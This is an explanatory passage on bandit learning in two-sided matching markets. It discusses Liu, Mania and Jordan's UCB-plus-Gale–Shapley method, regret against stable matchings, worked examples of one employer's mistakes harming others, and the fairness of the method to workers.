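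If the learners were employers and the options were workers, this method would be fair to the employers. Workers in the model have no preferences and gain nothing from being chosen, so the method does not limit how often a worker goes without work.

### Workers who can turn employers down

In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019), the employers are the learners, and each must learn from experience how well each worker does its tasks. Every worker has a fixed ranking of the employers. If several employers approach the same worker in a round, she works for the one she ranks highest and the others get nobody.

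The aim is a stable matching like the one in Peng and Garg's model, in which no employer and worker would both leave their matches for each other. There can be several stable matchings, and the standard way to find one is the Gale–Shapley method. One side makes offers, and each member of the other side holds on to the best offer they have received so far. This produces the stable matching that is best for everyone making offers and worst for everyone receiving them. In the version that Liu, Mania and Jordan study, the employers make the offers.

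In each round, every employer sends a platform a ranking of the workers, ordered by average results plus a UCB-style bonus. The platform computes the stable matching from these rankings and the workers' preferences. Liu, Mania and Jordan proved that each employer's regret, measured against the worker it would get in its worst stable matching, then grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if it is measured against the employer's best stable matching instead.

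This can happen because one employer's mistake greatly harms other employers without harming the employer that made it. One example has three employers and three workers, with these preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
| Employer 2 | Worker 2 | Worker 1 | Worker 3 |
| Employer 3 | Worker 3 | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
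| Worker 1 | Employer 2 | Employer 3 | Employer 1 |
| Worker 2 | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Employer 3 |
| Worker 3 | Employer 3 | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |

If the employers know their preferences, each gets its first choice. Suppose employer 3 wrongly thinks worker 1 is better than worker 3 and makes worker 1 an offer. Worker 1 prefers employer 3 to employer 1, so employer 1 loses her and turns to worker 2. Worker 2 prefers employer 1 to employer 2, so employer 2 turns to worker 1, who prefers employer 2 to employer 3. Employer 3 ends up with worker 3, its true favourite, while employers 1 and 2 each get their second choice.

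Employer 3 never works with worker 1, so it never gets the results that would correct its mistake. UCB's optimism about an untested option leads a single learner to test it, but here the other employers' offers prevent the test, and this can happen in every round.

The mistake causes regret for the employers but benefits the workers. When every employer gets its first choice, worker 1 is with her least favourite employer and worker 2 is with her second choice. After the mistake, each of the three workers has her favourite employer, and the matching is still stable.

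An employer that can hardly tell two workers apart can also harm another employer for a long time. Suppose both workers prefer employer 1, and they are worth 0.70 and 0.69 to employer 1 but 0.30 and 0.80 to employer 2. Telling 0.70 from 0.69 takes about 10,000 rounds. If employer 1 chooses the wrong worker in half of those rounds, it loses 50 and employer 2 loses 2,500. Employer 1 has little reason to learn faster, because the delay hardly affects it.

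An employer can't do much better than its best stable match by lying to the platform. If all the others send honest UCB rankings, the gain from lying, measured against that match, grows no faster than log T. When there are several stable matchings, Liu, Mania and Jordan leave open whether lying could move an employer from its worst stable match to a better one.

The method needs a platform that everyone trusts, or at least an agreed timetable. In the version without a platform, employers try workers in random orders for a fixed period. Each then approaches its favourite, moves to the next when refused, and stays with the last worker who accepted. The employers need to know the smallest important difference between workers to choose a good length for the trial period, but they can't know this before the trial.

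Stability protects workers in one respect, since no employer takes a worker it likes less over one who would rather work there. But the learning guarantees are for the employers, and the platform aims for the stable matching that is worst for the workers. If there are more workers than employers, some go without work in every round, and the method does not require the platform to give them a turn.
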